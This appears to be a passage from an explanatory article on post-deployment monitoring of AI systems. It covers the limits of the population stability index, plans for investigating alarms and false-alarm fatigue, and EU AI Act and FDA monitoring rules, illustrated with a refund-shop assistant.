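The PSI would therefore correctly indicate a major shift, but it doesn't measure how much the shift matters. If disputed deliveries had risen only to 34%, the PSI would have been about 0.1, at the edge of the stable range, although the success rate would have fallen from 85% to 78%. And if the assistant handled both kinds of request equally well, a shift with a PSI of 0.42 would not change the success rate.

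The population stability index (PSI), like any measure of inputs, can stay at zero when the criterion changes. A PSI calculated from an unchanged model's scores can also stay at zero.

The conventional thresholds also ignore the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, chance makes the shares differ a little, and the average PSI is roughly

(number of groups − 1) × (1 / new cases + 1 / old cases)

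With ten groups, 50 new cases and a very large set of old ones, the average PSI when nothing has changed is 0.18, well above the limit for "stable". With 200 new cases it is 0.045, and with 10,000 it is about 0.001. This helps explain why the PSI raised so many more false alarms in Singh's experiment with 50 records a day than with 200. A company that uses the same threshold for a small branch and a national business will get many false alarms from the branch and may miss modest shifts in the national data.

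The workshop participants said companies might nevertheless rely on such figures because of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. The shop, for example, has 10,000 requests a day to put into a PSI and only 100 verdicts.

### Deciding in advance what an alarm means

In factory quality control, engineers first measure the process during a baseline period of normal running, investigate any odd results, and use the rest to set the control limits. They also write down what operators should do after an alarm, including what to check first and when to stop production.

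Monitoring an AI system requires a plan for investigating alarms, because the same alarm can have many causes. Feng and colleagues, half of whom worked at the FDA, describe a quality-assurance team that investigates each alarm and decides whether to update the model or the way it receives data. In their example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions, an alarm might occur because doctors started using the model only for difficult patients or too early in a hospital stay, or because insurers changed which treatments they cover for patients with a given risk. A team that retrained the model after every alarm could miss the actual problem.

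The refund shop's plan could start with the easiest checks. Staff would look for changes in the software or the judge, then compare success rates for similar requests. If the rates had fallen, they would check whether the same replies still led to the same outcomes, and ask reviewers to judge some old cases again. Finally, they would ask the managers whether they wanted the new verdicts. The plan should name a manager who can answer, because the reviewers may have changed their standard without permission.

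Too many false alarms can make people stop following the plan. Suppose the shop has 20 charts, and each gives one false alarm every 100 days. Together they produce 73 false alarms a year. If the shop has two real changes a year and each triggers one alarm, fewer than 3% of alarms are real. Staff who investigate 30 alarms in a row and find nothing may reasonably start to ignore them. The shop could raise the thresholds, which would slow detection, or require a second piece of evidence before asking people to investigate.

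### What European law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on sale. The companies must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime and check that they still comply with the Act, so that any need for immediate corrective or preventive action is found. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, but the refund assistant probably would not count.

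Each provider must also write a monitoring plan. The original Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to set a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, replaced this requirement with guidance due by 2 September 2027, which will include a voluntary template. Lawmakers wanted to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

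The amendment also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The main new duties that began on 2 August 2026 were about transparency, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI, according to a law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

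It is less clear when Article 72 itself applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the rules that classify those systems as high-risk, and the requirements that a provider would check them against, don't apply until 2028. Systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

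Article 72 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require providers to check that the objective still holds. Compliance with the Act is mostly assessed against the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. Monitoring could still expose an outdated objective if it led to harm or broke one of the Act's requirements. But the exemption for older systems depends on whether their design changes, and an objective can become outdated while the design stays the same. A lender could therefore keep using an exempt model after the model's definition of a good borrower had become outdated, and leaving the model unchanged would help keep it exempt.

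### What US agencies ask for

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused, whether or not the devices use AI. The FDA's more specific policies on monitoring AI are still largely drafts, questions and nonbinding advice. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation and that regulators have had no central way to track how they perform after deployment. The agency has now awarded a contract to develop one.

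The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime, including monitoring them in use. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to finalize the guidance. The FDA had put it on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, below its top priorities.

A separate policy covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, these plans include performance requirements, and the FDA's 2025 guidance on writing them for AI devices is nonbinding. A plan helps the manufacturer update a model, but the manufacturer needs another way to find out that doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease.

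In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models, and asked for comments on monitoring, among other topics (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underlying a device as well as the device itself. If another company supplies that model, an update could change the device's answers without any change by the manufacturer.

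The FDA has also asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday clinical use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists clinical outcomes, user feedback and review by human experts among the topics. Expert review is the most likely to reveal a changed criterion, because doctors can judge old and new cases by current guidelines.

NIST's report on the workshops describes gaps in current practice and sets no requirements. It divides monitoring into six categories, and the closest to this problem covers the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?" The report mentions that long-term tracking may be necessary to notice changes in people's preferences, and includes open questions about when to re-evaluate a system. But it doesn't propose a regular check that the original intention is still right. Without one, the refund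 assistant could keep closing tickets at the first reply, as its designers intended, long after the shop had started to care whether customers had to come back.
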